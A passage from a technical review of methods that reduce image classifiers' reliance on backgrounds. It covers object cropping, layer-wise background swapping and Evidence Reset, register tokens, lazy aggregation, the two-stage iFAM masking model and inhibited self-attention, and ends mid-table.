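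Information recorded separately from the pictures provides a better argument for context. The fungus photographs come with a note of the habitat. Without adding a second image classifier, Janouskova and colleagues adjusted the object classifier's predictions using how often each species occurs in each habitat. This raised accuracy from 44.00% to 48.22%, averaged over five training runs.

The 2025 version of the method needs no text prompt at test time. Its detector proposes several boxes and gives each a score w for how much it looks like an object. For each box, the classifier also has a confidence p in its prediction. The method selects the box k with the highest product of w and p, and uses its prediction if

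$$w_k\,p_k > w_1\,p_F$$

where w₁ is the highest object score in the picture and p_F is the confidence of the whole-image prediction. Otherwise the whole-image prediction stands. The table shows accuracies for a small ConvNeXt with its ordinary ImageNet weights and, in the last row, the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with corrected labels.

| Test images | Whole image | Object only | Combined |
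|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.35% | 82.23% | 83.38% |
| Hard ImageNet (typical backgrounds) | 81.33% | 76.40% | 81.33% |
| ImageNet-A (images chosen because classifiers fail on them) | 10.36% | 29.99% | 25.64% |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and viewpoints) | 25.70% | 39.25% | 37.86% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 88.5% | 92.1% | 91.4% |

The combination kept most of the object classifier's advantage on unusual backgrounds and avoided its loss on Hard ImageNet, where the background is strongly associated with the object. The combination lost 0.7 points on Waterbirds. Janouskova and colleagues note that some of its gain over the whole image again comes from averaging out the errors of two predictions.

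Cropping enlarges the object as well as removing the background, and the enlargement may account for most of the improvement on ObjectNet. Cropping every picture to its centre, without locating the object, raised accuracy there to 37.53%. On ImageNet-A the same centre crop reached only 13.77%, so locating the object mattered much more.

Detector errors also account for some of the losses, not just missing context. On Hard ImageNet, the detector often picked the wrong object. When Janouskova and colleagues gave it the true label, the combined prediction became more accurate than the whole-image one. On ordinary ImageNet, their 2024 object classifier reached 85.56% with boxes found using the true label, about three points better than the whole image. Without the label, the 2025 version trained on crops reached 81.48%. Most of this four-point difference probably reflects how often the detector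 finds the right object, and until that is settled, no one can tell how much accuracy is lost by removing the background.

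## How background information spreads through the layers

Late masking did poorly on the bird photographs because, by the last layer, the features at the bird's position already contained background information. Wang and Lu measured how early this happens by replacing the background inside a trained network, one layer at a time. Information also flows from the object into the background tokens, so masking too late can discard some information about the object as well.

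### Swapping the background tokens at one layer

Wang and Lu paired each Waterbirds picture with a copy that shows the same bird on the opposite kind of background, so a landbird on land gets a copy on water. They also used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of urban and country cars. In its training images, the scene behind the car and a second object each match the car's class 95% of the time. For UrbanCars, the copy either changes the scene or leaves out the second object.

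The swap replaces the background tokens of the original run with those from the copy's run. Wang and Lu test it separately on the patch embeddings and on the output of each of the 12 layers, and they never swap the class token.

Let z be the classifier's score for the class it predicted from the original image. The withdrawability at layer l is the share of the background's effect that the swap undoes:

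$$W_l=\frac{z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{swap at }l}}{z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{copy}}}$$

Suppose the score is 6 with the original background, 2 with the replacement and 3 after the swap. Withdrawability is then (6 − 3) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. If a swap at a later layer leaves the score at 5.5, withdrawability there is 0.125.

Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which the copy lowered the score by at least 0.5, about half of the otherwise usable pairs. The results therefore describe images on which the classifier demonstrably used the background or the second object.

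A second measure, locality, describes where the two runs differ. For each token u, let a(u) be the length of the difference between its vectors in the two runs, and let B be the set of background tokens. Then

$$L_l=\frac{\sum_{u\in B}a_l(u)}{\sum_{\text{all }u}a_l(u)}$$

Locality is the share of the total difference between the two versions that falls at the background positions. If the differences add up to 60 at those positions and 20 everywhere else, locality is 60 / 80 = 0.75. Locality starts near 1, because both versions show the same bird, and falls as attention spreads the difference to the bird tokens and the class token.

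### The depth at which the swap stops working

Wang and Lu define "evidence lock-in" as the point from which withdrawability stays at or below 0.20 for at least three layers in a row. The table shows results for ViT-B/16, the base-sized transformer.

| Dataset | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth | Middle half of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.1% | 57% | 50–65% |
| UrbanCars | 89.4% | 62% | 54–71% |

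In a 12-layer network, 57% of the depth is around the seventh layer. From that point on, the bird tokens and the class token carry so much of the background's influence that replacing the background tokens hardly changes the prediction. In a ResNet-50, lock-in came slightly later, at 61% and 66% of the depth.

Some loss of control is unavoidable. If the classifier reads only the class token, as it normally does in ViT-B/16, a swap after the last layer cannot change the prediction, so withdrawability there is 0 by construction. The result is informative because control disappears long before that layer. The exact depth depends on the threshold. Averaged over both datasets and architectures, the median depth was 69% with a threshold of 0.10 and 56% with 0.30. Swapping a wider area moved lock-in to later layers but did not prevent it.

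Wang and Lu also report that locality fell before withdrawability in 88.5% of the Waterbirds pairs for which they could identify the layer of each decline. This would leave a stretch of layers in which the background's influence has begun to spread but the background tokens still control it. The evidence for this order is weaker because it depends on two thresholds that are hard to compare: half the initial value for locality and 0.20 for withdrawability. Locality also depends on the size of the background. If the background fills 147 of the 197 tokens, locality is still 0.75 when the difference has spread evenly over all 197.

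### Repairing the tokens partway through

In ordinary use, a classifier receives an image without a copy, so there are no tokens to swap in. Wang and Lu's method, Evidence Reset, predicts them instead. One small network reconstructs the background tokens from the other tokens, and another chooses which layer to repair or chooses to make no repair. The second network is trained to choose the layer before lock-in with the highest value of (1 − L) × W. The reconstruction network learns to match the copy's tokens, the copy's prediction and the true label, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. At test time, the method still needs a mask that marks the background.

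The next table gives accuracies averaged over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. "Usual" images have a background that matches the class. On UrbanCars, the second object also matches the class.

| Treatment | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, usual | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 98.1% | 47.7% | 98.3% |
| Removal at the input | 85.7% | 93.0% | 63.8% | 90.7% |
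| Repair at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 96.9% | 73.9% | 96.1% |
| Repair at a chosen layer | 93.8% | 97.2% | 77.3% | 96.5% |

For ViT-B/16 alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.0% without treatment, 86.8% with removal at the input and 94.5% with repair at a chosen layer.

Removal at the input looks much worse here than early masking did in the bird experiments, where it reached 97.2% in the worst group. The early-masking classifiers did better because they trained on masked images and never had a background to learn from. Wang and Lu fine-tuned their classifier on whole images and then kept it fixed, so it had already learned to use the background when they removed the original one. That also explains the drop from 98.1% to 93.0% on images with the usual background, where the background had been helping.

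Wang and Lu's version of removal also replaces the old background with another, which the classifier can still use. They describe the replacement as the same edit that produced the copies. On Waterbirds, this edit would move every waterbird on land onto water and vice versa, so the easy and difficult groups would trade places and worst-group accuracy should stay near 76%. The reported 85.7% would fit random backgrounds better, since about half of the waterbirds would then be on water. Wang and Lu use random backgrounds in some of their checks, but do not mention them for this comparison.

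Repairs worked best around the middle of the network. With the same layer used for every image, ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.5% at a tenth of the depth, 91.8% halfway and 83.6% at 92% of the depth. Wang and Lu attribute the weaker early result to a lack of context in the tokens the network has to use to reconstruct the others.

The late result is also surprising because changing the background tokens at 92% of the depth should hardly matter for most images, yet accuracy was still 6.6 points higher than without treatment. The reconstruction network may be adding useful information about the bird to the background tokens, which then reaches the class token in the last layer. Some of the gain would then come from extra training and not from removing the background. However, training without the true labels lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points across both datasets,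 so the labels cannot explain much of the gain. Wang and Lu's baselines do not include a classifier trained directly on the replaced backgrounds, which would be a useful comparison because this approach worked well for Roder and Schweighofer.

Wang and Lu also tested faulty masks, and found that holes covering 40% of the background mask lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.4% to 70.7%. The 85.4%, measured with a perfect mask, is about eight points below their main result for the same dataset, and they do not explain why. The main result is itself below the 95.8% of a plain fine-tuned DINOv2 model, which needs no mask but had far more pre-training.

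### Object information in background tokens

Researchers first noticed the flow from object to background as a flaw in attention maps. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found bright spots in the maps of several large vision transformers, mostly on uniform background. The tokens at these spots had vectors of unusually large length, or norm. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150.

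To find out what these high-norm tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on one token at a time. From an ordinary token, the classifier recovered the patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time, and from a high-norm token 22.8%. For the 200 bird species of CUB, the order was reversed:

| Token used to identify the species | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random ordinary patch token | 18.6% |
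| Random high-norm patch token | 84.9% |
| Class token | 91.3% |

A token that started as a patch of plain background can identify the bird in an image almost as well as the class token. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network detects patches that repeat their neighbours and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

Their remedy is to add register tokens, extra input tokens that belong to no patch. Like the class token, each starts as a learned vector and takes part in attention, but the model discards it after the last layer. With four registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and a large DINOv2 model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), attention still concentrates on a few tokens, but registers move this concentration from background patches to themselves. *Vision Transformers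 Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to get a similar effect without retraining, by editing the neurons that create the high-norm tokens.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues later repeated the experiments on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They found high-norm tokens in some small models too, although Darcet and colleagues had linked these tokens to model size, and they found bright spots in attention maps at tokens of ordinary norm. *UniRefiner* (2026) distinguishes tokens that describe the whole scene from those that stay nearly the same in every image and those dominated by more informative neighbours. An unusual token in the background therefore does not necessarily contain information about the object.

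Where attention has moved information between positions, a mask applied in a late layer discards object information stored at background positions and keeps background information stored at the object's position. A mask at the input avoids both errors because it acts before attention has moved any information.

### Lazy aggregation

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high-norm tokens are only one symptom of a more general tendency. They score each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the class token, then check whether the highest-scoring patch lies inside the annotated box around the object. The Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images for which it does. A vision transformer scored 42.7% and a ResNet 68.4%, with the average of all the ResNet's features used in place of a class token. Adding registers removed the transformer's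 high-norm tokens but did not improve its score, which was 41.5%.

They then masked input patches of a trained ViT-B/16. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with those whose tokens most resembled the class token (the highest scores), did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet and could raise it by about a point. Masking the 70% with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by up to 60 points.

Shi and colleagues explain this with what they call lazy aggregation. A training label applies to the whole image, so training does not force information about the object to stay in the patches that show it. Background patches usually outnumber object patches, and global attention lets object information spread to them from the first layer on. The class token can then collect that information from the background patches.

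Shi and colleagues call this a shortcut through the background, but it differs from using grass to recognise a cow. Here the background tokens store information about the object, and the prediction need not depend on what the background shows. The masking test supports this reading, because accuracy would have fallen if masking had removed evidence the network needed. Shi and colleagues also suggest that, early in training, the class token gathers background information that correlates with the label. That would be an ordinary background shortcut, but the masking test does not support this suggestion.

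To test the two suspected causes, the researchers trained transformers with larger patches, which reduces the share of background tokens, and with windowed attention, which lets patches exchange information only within small blocks.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| Base size, 16-pixel patches | 62% | 44% |
| Base size, 28-pixel patches | 55% | 52% |
| Small, global attention | 72.3% | 50.1% |
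| Small, windows in four layers | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| Small, windows in all layers | 63.9% | 59.8% |

Both changes moved the highest score onto the object more often, but both lowered accuracy. The patch test is hard to interpret because larger patches not only lowered the share of background tokens by about 10% but also cut the number of tokens in a 224-pixel image from 196 to 64, which divided the picture much more coarsely. The windows test the role of attention more directly. Even with windows in every layer, the highest-scoring patch was outside the box in 40% of the images, so global attention cannot be the only cause.

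The remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the network forms its summary of the image. It replaces the usual class token with an average over selected patches, chosen separately for each entry (channel) of the patch vectors. The method first smooths each patch's vector along its channels by damping the high frequencies. If x is the original value in a channel and x̂ the smoothed one, the stability score is

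$$S=\frac{\hat{x}}{|\hat{x}-x|+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A value of 2.0 that smoothing changes to 1.9 scores about 19, while one that drops to 1.0 scores about 1. For every channel, the model averages the K patches with the highest scores. Shi and colleagues expect object patches to vary less along the channels than background patches. Why they should is unclear, since the order of a transformer's channels has no meaning at the start of training, although training with this rule could give it one.

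LaSt-ViT raised the Point-in-Box score from 42.7% to 55.1% for the label-trained transformer, from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and from 39.8% to 50.1% for CLIP. It also eliminated the high-norm tokens. Segmentation improved much more. In a CLIP-type model trained with K = 98 (half of the patches), the overlap between predicted and true regions on the VOC photographs rose from 10.7% to 75.9%, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 55.8% to 56.2%.

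Most of the segmentation gain does not require the stability score. Max pooling, which takes the largest value in each channel, already reached 71.9%, although its ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 53.1%. The most important change seems to be that the summary no longer draws on every patch. Shi and colleagues' 12 benchmarks measure how well the features locate and outline objects. None of them changes the background behind an object, so they do not show whether the model became less dependent on the background.

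### Local attention at test time

Restricting global attention made a classifier less robust in an earlier test by Ghosal and colleagues, although it might be expected to help by reducing the mixing of object and background. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds with ordinary attention and then, only at test time, let each patch attend only to patches within a certain distance. The class token could still attend to every patch.

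Worst-group accuracy fell as the attention distance got shorter. At a distance of 2, the model misclassified every waterbird on land. It also became less likely to make the same prediction for the same bird on water and on land, which it had done for 93.9% of pairs with full attention. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that global attention makes transformers more robust to background shortcuts.

This restriction stops distant patches, including distant parts of the bird, from exchanging information, but the class token still reads every background token. A background mask instead removes the background and lets all the bird's patches attend to one another.

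The flow of information from object to background may explain why the damage was so severe. Ghosal and colleagues also traced attention through the layers of the unrestricted model and found that patches throughout the image, including the background, attended most to the bird's beak, claws and feathers. Background tokens far from the bird would therefore normally contain information about it. Under local attention, these tokens can no longer get that information directly, so the class token draws on tokens that contain information about little except land or water.

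The test also ran a fixed network under a condition absent from its training, much as removal at the input did in Wang and Lu's experiment. Shi and colleagues' windowed transformers were trained with their restriction in place, but their scores measure where the class token's closest match lies, not accuracy on unusual backgrounds. Training a transformer with local attention from the start and testing it on Waterbirds would separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of imposing it after training.

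## Learning the mask: a two-stage transformer

Early masking gave the best results on the bird photographs, but it relied on a segmentation network trained on outlines drawn by people. In June 2025, Aniraj and colleagues posted a paper describing a model that learns its mask from image labels alone. They named the model iFAM after the paper's original title, Inherently Faithful Attention Maps, which they later changed. iFAM contains two vision transformers. Stage 1, the selector, processes the whole image and chooses patches. Stage 2, the predictor, classifies the image from those patches only.

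A network often needs the surroundings to find an object, since a few brown patches could be part of a bird or a branch. In iFAM, only stage 1 can use the surroundings.

### Finding parts from image labels

Stage 1 comes from *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method by the same group. *PDiscoFormer* divides objects into a fixed number of parts, K, such as a bird's head, wings and legs. Its training data contained images and class labels but no information about parts.

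The network is a base-sized DINOv2 model, almost entirely frozen. Training changes only the class token, the register tokens, the position embeddings and a few new layers. The new layers include K + 1 learned vectors called prototypes, one for each part and one for the background. The model measures the distance between the final token z of patch i and every prototype p, then turns the distances into weights that sum to 1:

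$$a_i^k=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert z_i-p^k\rVert^2+\gamma_k\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K+1}\exp\left(-\lVert z_i-p^l\rVert^2+\gamma_l\right)}$$

Without the γ terms, this is an ordinary softmax. If a patch's squared distances to the prototypes for head, wing and background are 1, 2 and 4, its weights are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The γ terms are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, which gives each part the highest weight with a probability equal to its softmax weight, so the head gets the highest weight in 70.5% of draws. A patch near the border between two parts therefore keeps switching between them during training, which encourages the network to place it clearly in one.

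For each part, the model sums the patch tokens using these weights, then normalises the result with learned settings specific to that part. A single linear classifier converts each part's vector into class scores, and the model averages the scores. The background vector does not contribute. During training, the model randomly drops whole part vectors at a rate of 30%, so that it cannot rely on one part alone.

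The classification loss alone would allow any division of the image that helps predict the label, so six further losses shape the parts. The table shows the effect, on CUB with 16 parts, of removing one loss at a time, as reported by Aniraj and colleagues. Agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which compares the discovered parts with annotated ones (0% is chance and 100% is a perfect match).

| Loss removed | What the loss encourages | Agreement | Accuracy |
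|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.8% | 88.7% |
| Total variation | Each part forms one or a few connected areas | 51.8% | 80.2% |
| Entropy | Each patch belongs clearly to one part | 45.7% | 88.2% |
| Orthogonality | Different parts have different vectors | 50.9% | 88.6% |
| Equivariance | Parts follow the object when the image shifts, turns or changes size | 30.6% | 83.7% |
| Part presence | Every part appears somewhere in each training batch | 34.3% | 89.0% |
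| Background presence | Every image contains background, preferably near its border | 43.1% | 83.6% |

Total variation adds up the changes in weight between neighbouring patches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\nabla a_i^k\right|$$

Here N is the number of patches. A solid square block of 16 patches has 16 outer edges where the weight changes, while 16 scattered patches have 64. The loss therefore favours connected areas without limiting their size or shape.

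The entropy loss is the sum of −a log a over all patches and parts, divided by K + 1. A patch split evenly between two parts adds 0.69 to the sum, and one split 99 to 1 adds 0.06. The background loss multiplies each patch's background weight by a factor that rises from 0 at the centre of the image to 1 in the corners, so background near the border satisfies this loss most easily.

PDiscoFormer builds on PDiscoNet, which required every part to be small and compact. This rule suits birds better than flowers, whose petals may fill most of a photograph. Both methods were tested on a flower dataset with the same DINOv2 backbone and eight parts. PDiscoNet classified 97.4% of the images correctly, but its parts had an overlap of only 13.2% with the true flower area. PDiscoFormer reached 99.6% accuracy and 69.6% overlap.

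PDiscoNet could probably classify flowers well even if its parts were badly placed because, as in late masking, it forms the parts from features it has already computed. PDiscoFormer has the same weakness.

The looser shape rules also depend heavily on DINOv2. When a convolutional ResNet-101 replaced it, PDiscoFormer's training collapsed on the flower dataset, with accuracy below 9% for every number of parts tested.

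### From soft parts to a hard mask

iFAM converts the part weights into a hard mask. A patch whose highest weight belongs to the background drops out, and all other patches go to stage 2. The kept patches can attend to one another whichever part they belong to. The mask applies in every layer, through the matrix of zeros and minus infinities described earlier, and no added residual path brings the removed patches back.

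For a given selection, the removed patches have no effect on stage 2, but stage 1 still receives the background, so a new background can change which patches stage 2 gets.

A removed token that may not attend to anything has an undefined softmax, so its row of the attention matrix needs special handling. *Add a private _safe_softmax (#131060)*, a note on a change to the neural-network library PyTorch, describes two options for such rows: spread the attention evenly, or return the error value NaN ("not a number"). The developers had chosen NaN, partly because it was easier to implement and users could discard the affected rows.

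In a transformer with several layers, discarding the undefined rows at the end is too late, because the NaNs have already spread to the kept tokens. In the next layer, a kept token gives the removed token a weight of zero, but zero times NaN is NaN. *Masked Query Gradient Flow to Keys and Values*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, reports the same problem in the gradients, even when the loss ignores the masked row. Setting the undefined rows to zero avoids the problem, as do one-way masking and deleting the tokens.

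A hard mask also makes stage 1 difficult to train. Gradient descent adjusts a network by calculating how tiny changes would affect the loss. If a patch's background weight falls from 0.60 to 0.59, the patch is still dropped, stage 2's output stays the same, and the gradient is zero. iFAM avoids this with a straight-through gradient, which uses the hard mask to compute the prediction and a soft mask to compute the gradient.

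Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, use the same technique in a later model and write it as

$$H=\text{sg}(H_{\text{hard}})+\left(H_{\text{soft}}-\text{sg}(H_{\text{soft}})\right)$$

H is the output of an attention operation, computed with either the hard or the soft mask. The function sg, for "stop gradient", leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant in gradient calculations. The two soft terms cancel in the prediction, leaving the hard output, while the gradient comes only from the soft output because the constants have zero gradient.

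Suppose stage 1 has removed a patch that shows a bird's tail. If including the patch would help stage 2, the soft gradient gradually lowers the patch's background weight until stage 1 selects it. If the mask were hard in the backward pass as well as the forward pass, gradients would reach only the patches already selected. Aniraj and colleagues point out that gradients from stage 2 could then cause stage 1 to shrink a part but not to expand it.

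If water predicted the label, the straight-through gradient would train the selector to choose patches of water as readily as patches of the object. Only the DINOv2 features and the part-shaping losses counteract this. Joint training also lets the selector encode the label in its choice of patches, which is a separate problem from including background.

### Results on changed backgrounds

Aniraj and colleagues used a different number of parts for almost every test. The table compares each of their main results with a relevant baseline.

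| Test and measure | Baseline | Baseline score | iFAM | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | Fine-tuned DINOv2 | 95.8% | 97.0% | 16 |
| MetaShift, worst-group accuracy | Attention layer on finished features | 83% | 88.6% | 4 |
| ImageNet-9, background gap (lower is better) | DINOv2 of the same size | 6.0 points | 2.4 points | 1 |
| 200-species Waterbirds, accuracy | Fine-tuned DINOv2 | 68.4% | 86.2% | 8 |
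| SIIM-ACR, worst-group AUC | PDiscoFormer (late masking) | 48.1% | 65.9% | 8 |

On two-class Waterbirds, which has known labelling errors, iFAM scores only 1.2 points higher than plain DINOv2. iFAM almost matches early masking with the true bird outlines (97.2%), so a better mask could hardly improve the score.

ImageNet-9 is a stronger test, because better pre-training had not solved it. Its nine classes share no parts, so iFAM used a single part for every kind of object. iFAM also had a smaller gap than larger networks, including a large vision transformer and a ResNet-152, so model size does not explain the result.

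The 200-species test allows a comparison with masks from a segmentation network trained on human outlines:

| Model | CUB, original photographs | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| PDiscoFormer, 8 parts | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| iFAM, 4 parts | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| iFAM, 8 parts | 90.4% | 86.2% |
| iFAM, 16 parts | 90.6% | 86.2% |
| Early masking with supervised masks | 91.4% | 88.8% |

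On new backgrounds, iFAM's classification accuracy comes within three points of that achieved with the supervised masks, although its masks are much less accurate. They overlap the true bird area by 64% with four parts and by 70% with sixteen, whereas the supervised masks' Dice score of 91.8% corresponds to an overlap of about 85%. Classification accuracy hardly changes between four and sixteen parts, even though the masks improve. This fits Roder and Schweighofer's finding that a mask may include some background without much harm, as long as it does not cut off part of the bird.

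On the original photographs, iFAM is 1.0 to 1.5 points less accurate than fine-tuned DINOv2. This small loss is uncertain, because fine-tuned DINOv2 reached only 89.4% on these photographs in the group's 2023 experiment, and iFAM's accuracy is no lower than that.

For the chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues switched off the background-presence loss, because a collapsed lung can appear close to the edge of the image. They also compared iFAM with models that had additional labels:

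| Model | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.9% | 45.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 92.6% | 48.1% |
| RAD-DINO (pre-trained on chest X-rays) | 92.6% | 54.3% |
| GEORGE (finds hidden subgroups and trains for the worst one) | 92.0% | 63.4% |
| iFAM | 92.1% | 65.9% |
| Model with true bounding boxes | 92.4% | 72.0% |
| Model trained with disease outlines | 93.3% | 82.0% |

PDiscoFormer's worst-group score is slightly below chance, so the second stage makes a large difference. But iFAM is only 2.5 points ahead of GEORGE, which changes how a ResNet-50 is trained without masking any of the image, and 16 points behind the model trained with outlines of the disease. These differences barely show in the overall AUCs, which all lie between 90.9% and 93.3%.

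### Separating the causes

Aniraj and colleagues changed the four-part model one component at a time. The last two columns show worst-group accuracy on MetaShift and accuracy on 200-species Waterbirds, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

| Version | CUB | MetaShift | 200-species Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete iFAM | 90.1% | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| No second stage | 89.1% | 75.5% (−13.1) | 76.0% (−10.1) |
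| One part, no part-shaping losses | 90.3% | 79.1% (−9.5) | 80.2% (−5.9) |
| No classification loss in stage 1 | 88.9% | 82.3% (−6.3) | 85.0% (−1.1) |
| Frozen transformer in stage 2 | 89.1% | 85.0% (−3.6) | 83.7% (−2.4) |
| Soft masks | 90.6% | 86.3% (−2.3) | 85.7% (−0.4) |

Removing the second stage hurts performance most on both datasets. The second stage adds a transformer that can adapt to the task, so its benefit could come from extra training. But with that transformer frozen, the model still scores 9.5 points more than the single-stage model on MetaShift and 7.7 points more on the bird dataset, so extra training is unlikely to be the main reason. Most of the benefit seems to come from processing the image again without the background.

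The benefit on birds is also stable: the second stage adds 9.4 points with eight parts and 10.4 with sixteen. The size of the benefit depends on the late-masking model used for comparison. PDiscoFormer keeps most of its transformer frozen. The best late-masking model in the 2023 experiment, which had all its layers fine-tuned and used supervised masks, reached 84.5% on the same test. iFAM beats that by less than two points but does not need outlines.

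The MetaShift figure of 13.1 points may be too high. The single-stage model in the ablation scores 83.2% on average and 75.5% in the worst group, the same figures Aniraj and colleagues report elsewhere for PDiscoFormer with eight parts. If these are the same model, the ablation compares a single-stage model with eight parts to a two-stage model with four. iFAM with eight parts scored 78.8% in the worst group, only 3.3 points more than PDiscoFormer.

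Dropping the part-shaping losses also reduces performance a lot, but that version has one part instead of four. The ablation does not include a one-part model with the losses, so it does not separate the effects of the two changes. The good result on ImageNet-9 shows that one part can be enough, at least on a dataset without shared parts. The version without the losses is close to an ordinary selector and predictor trained together, and Aniraj and colleagues conclude that the losses account for the improvement over such designs.

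Joint training did significantly better than using a fixed selector, a saliency detector called FOUND that picks the patches before the predictor trains. A general saliency detector cannot adjust its selection to the task, whereas iFAM's stage 1 learns from stage 2's errors. Stage 1 also has its own classification loss, which improves the result on MetaShift by 6.3 points.

Using hard rather than soft masks made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. Soft masks lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on the birds and raised it by 0.5 on the original photographs. On MetaShift they lowered it by 2.3 points, or five or six test animals. The Gumbel noise and the entropy loss push the soft weights towards 0 or 1, so the soft mask probably behaves much like a hard one. However, only the hard mask guarantees that the removed patches do not influence stage 2.

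The most important choice is therefore to classify in a second pass that excludes the background. The evidence is clear on the birds and the X-rays, where the second stage added 17.8 points to the worst-group AUC. On MetaShift, the number of parts may matter more.

### The number of parts and the cost of a second pass

Going from four parts to eight lowered iFAM's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift from 88.6% to 78.8%. One of the eight parts covered indoor furnishings, which appear with cats in the training images. With two parts, one covered the animals and the other covered objects that often appear with them. Stage 1 had learned the shortcut and passed it to stage 2 as if it were part of the animal. A person who inspects the parts can remove such a part at test time, but the model cannot identify it.

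Choosing the number of parts is hard without images that have unusual backgrounds, because a part that covers furniture would not lower the score on a validation set from the same source as the training data. The number hardly matters for birds, perhaps because every image contains the same kind of object and extra parts can divide the bird more finely.

The patch grid also limits how closely the mask can follow an object's outline. Where a patch straddles the outline, a hard mask must either keep some background or cut off a piece of the object. Rawlekar and Gupta (2026) found a similar difficulty at the boundaries between parts. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, they examined more than 26,000 foreground patches and found that those overlapping such a boundary had less certain assignments than the others. Their method, Part-DINO, first divides the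 image along visible edges and then averages DINO features within each region. It produced better parts than other methods that need no training.

iFAM runs two transformers for every image. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, it processed 43 images per second at 518 by 518 pixels, the size used for the birds and X-rays, and 151 per second at 224 by 224. Training on eight A100 cards took 11 minutes for MetaShift, about 3 hours for each bird dataset, 5 hours for SIIM-ACR and 34 hours for ImageNet.

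The speeds do not reflect the time that could be saved by deleting the unselected patches once training is over. Stage 2 then needs only the selected patches, so it could process a much shorter list of tokens. During training it needs all the patches, because the straight-through gradient also has to reach those that stage 1 left out.

### A successor that isolates the parts

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments yet. Aniraj's *iFAM (cub-k8) Model Checkpoint* provides trained weights for the eight-part bird model and reports that the International Conference on Pattern Recognition accepted the paper for 2026.

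The group's 2026 follow-up paper on metonymy examines how information leaks between parts of an object. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, features from the patches on a bird's head predicted attributes of its wings almost as well as features from the wing patches did. iFAM does not prevent this leakage, because all the selected patches attend to one another in stage 2. In the new model, each part has its own copies of the class and register tokens, and patches attend only to patches of the same part.

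Aniraj and colleagues trained this model to predict attributes such as "hooked bill" and compared three kinds of mask, averaging the results over three training runs. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays. The CheXpert score is the share of cases in which the part with the strongest evidence for a finding overlapped the area that radiologists marked.

| Model | CUB, agreement with true parts | CelebA, agreement | CheXpert, overlap with disease |
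|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage | 50.3% | 49.5% | 58% |
| Two stages, soft masks | 42.0% | 69.4% | 28% |
| Two stages, hard masks | 71.0% | 80.3% | 56% |
| Two stages, straight-through gradient | 73.9% | 97.5% | 76% |

Soft masks did far worse here than in iFAM, but iFAM's ablation measured classification accuracy, while these scores measure where the parts lie. With a soft mask, a part can stay small and still draw information from outside it. A strictly isolated part has to cover everything needed for the prediction, and the straight-through gradient allows it to grow until it does.

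However, the CheXpert score favours large parts because any overlap counts, no matter how small. The straight-through model's parts covered both lungs, while those of the other models often concentrated on the left lung, so some of its lead may come from covering a larger area.

Isolation also lowered accuracy. Mean average precision on CelebA fell from 72.0% to 63.5%, and AUC on CheXpert from 87.6% to 81.0%. On CUB, precision fell by only half a point. The second stage cut the speed from 310 to 143 images per second.

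Adding the scores of both stages gave higher accuracy than the single-stage model on all three datasets, with an AUC of 88.4% on CheXpert. Aniraj and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can be both accurate and strictly local. But the combined prediction includes stage 1, which uses the whole image, so it is no longer guaranteed to be local.

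## Changing attention weights without removing patches

A hard mask can remove patches the classifier needs, and finding the object takes a second network or a second pass. Other methods keep every patch and make the model rely less on the background. Inhibited Self-Attention does this by changing the attention operation itself. Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning leaves the architecture unchanged and fine-tunes a trained model with a penalty for relying on the wrong regions.

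### Negative scores in attention

Softmax gives every patch a positive weight, even if its score is negative. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and −1 give the same weights as 5, 4 and 2. A background patch with a negative score therefore still adds a little of its content to the output.

Inhibited Self-Attention (ISA), a method from July 2026, uses negative scores to suppress irrelevant tokens. The idea comes from biological vision, where some signals inhibit others. ISA replaces the usual attention operation, adds almost no parameters or computation, and needs no object masks.

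Suppose a token's attention scores are 2 for a patch showing a bird's head, 1 for a patch showing its wing and −1 for a patch showing water. The table compares softmax with two simple kinds of inhibition. This simplified example illustrates the principle and omits the details of ISA's formula.

| Patch | Score | Ordinary softmax | Water's score lowered to −2 before softmax | 0.1 subtracted from water's weight after softmax |
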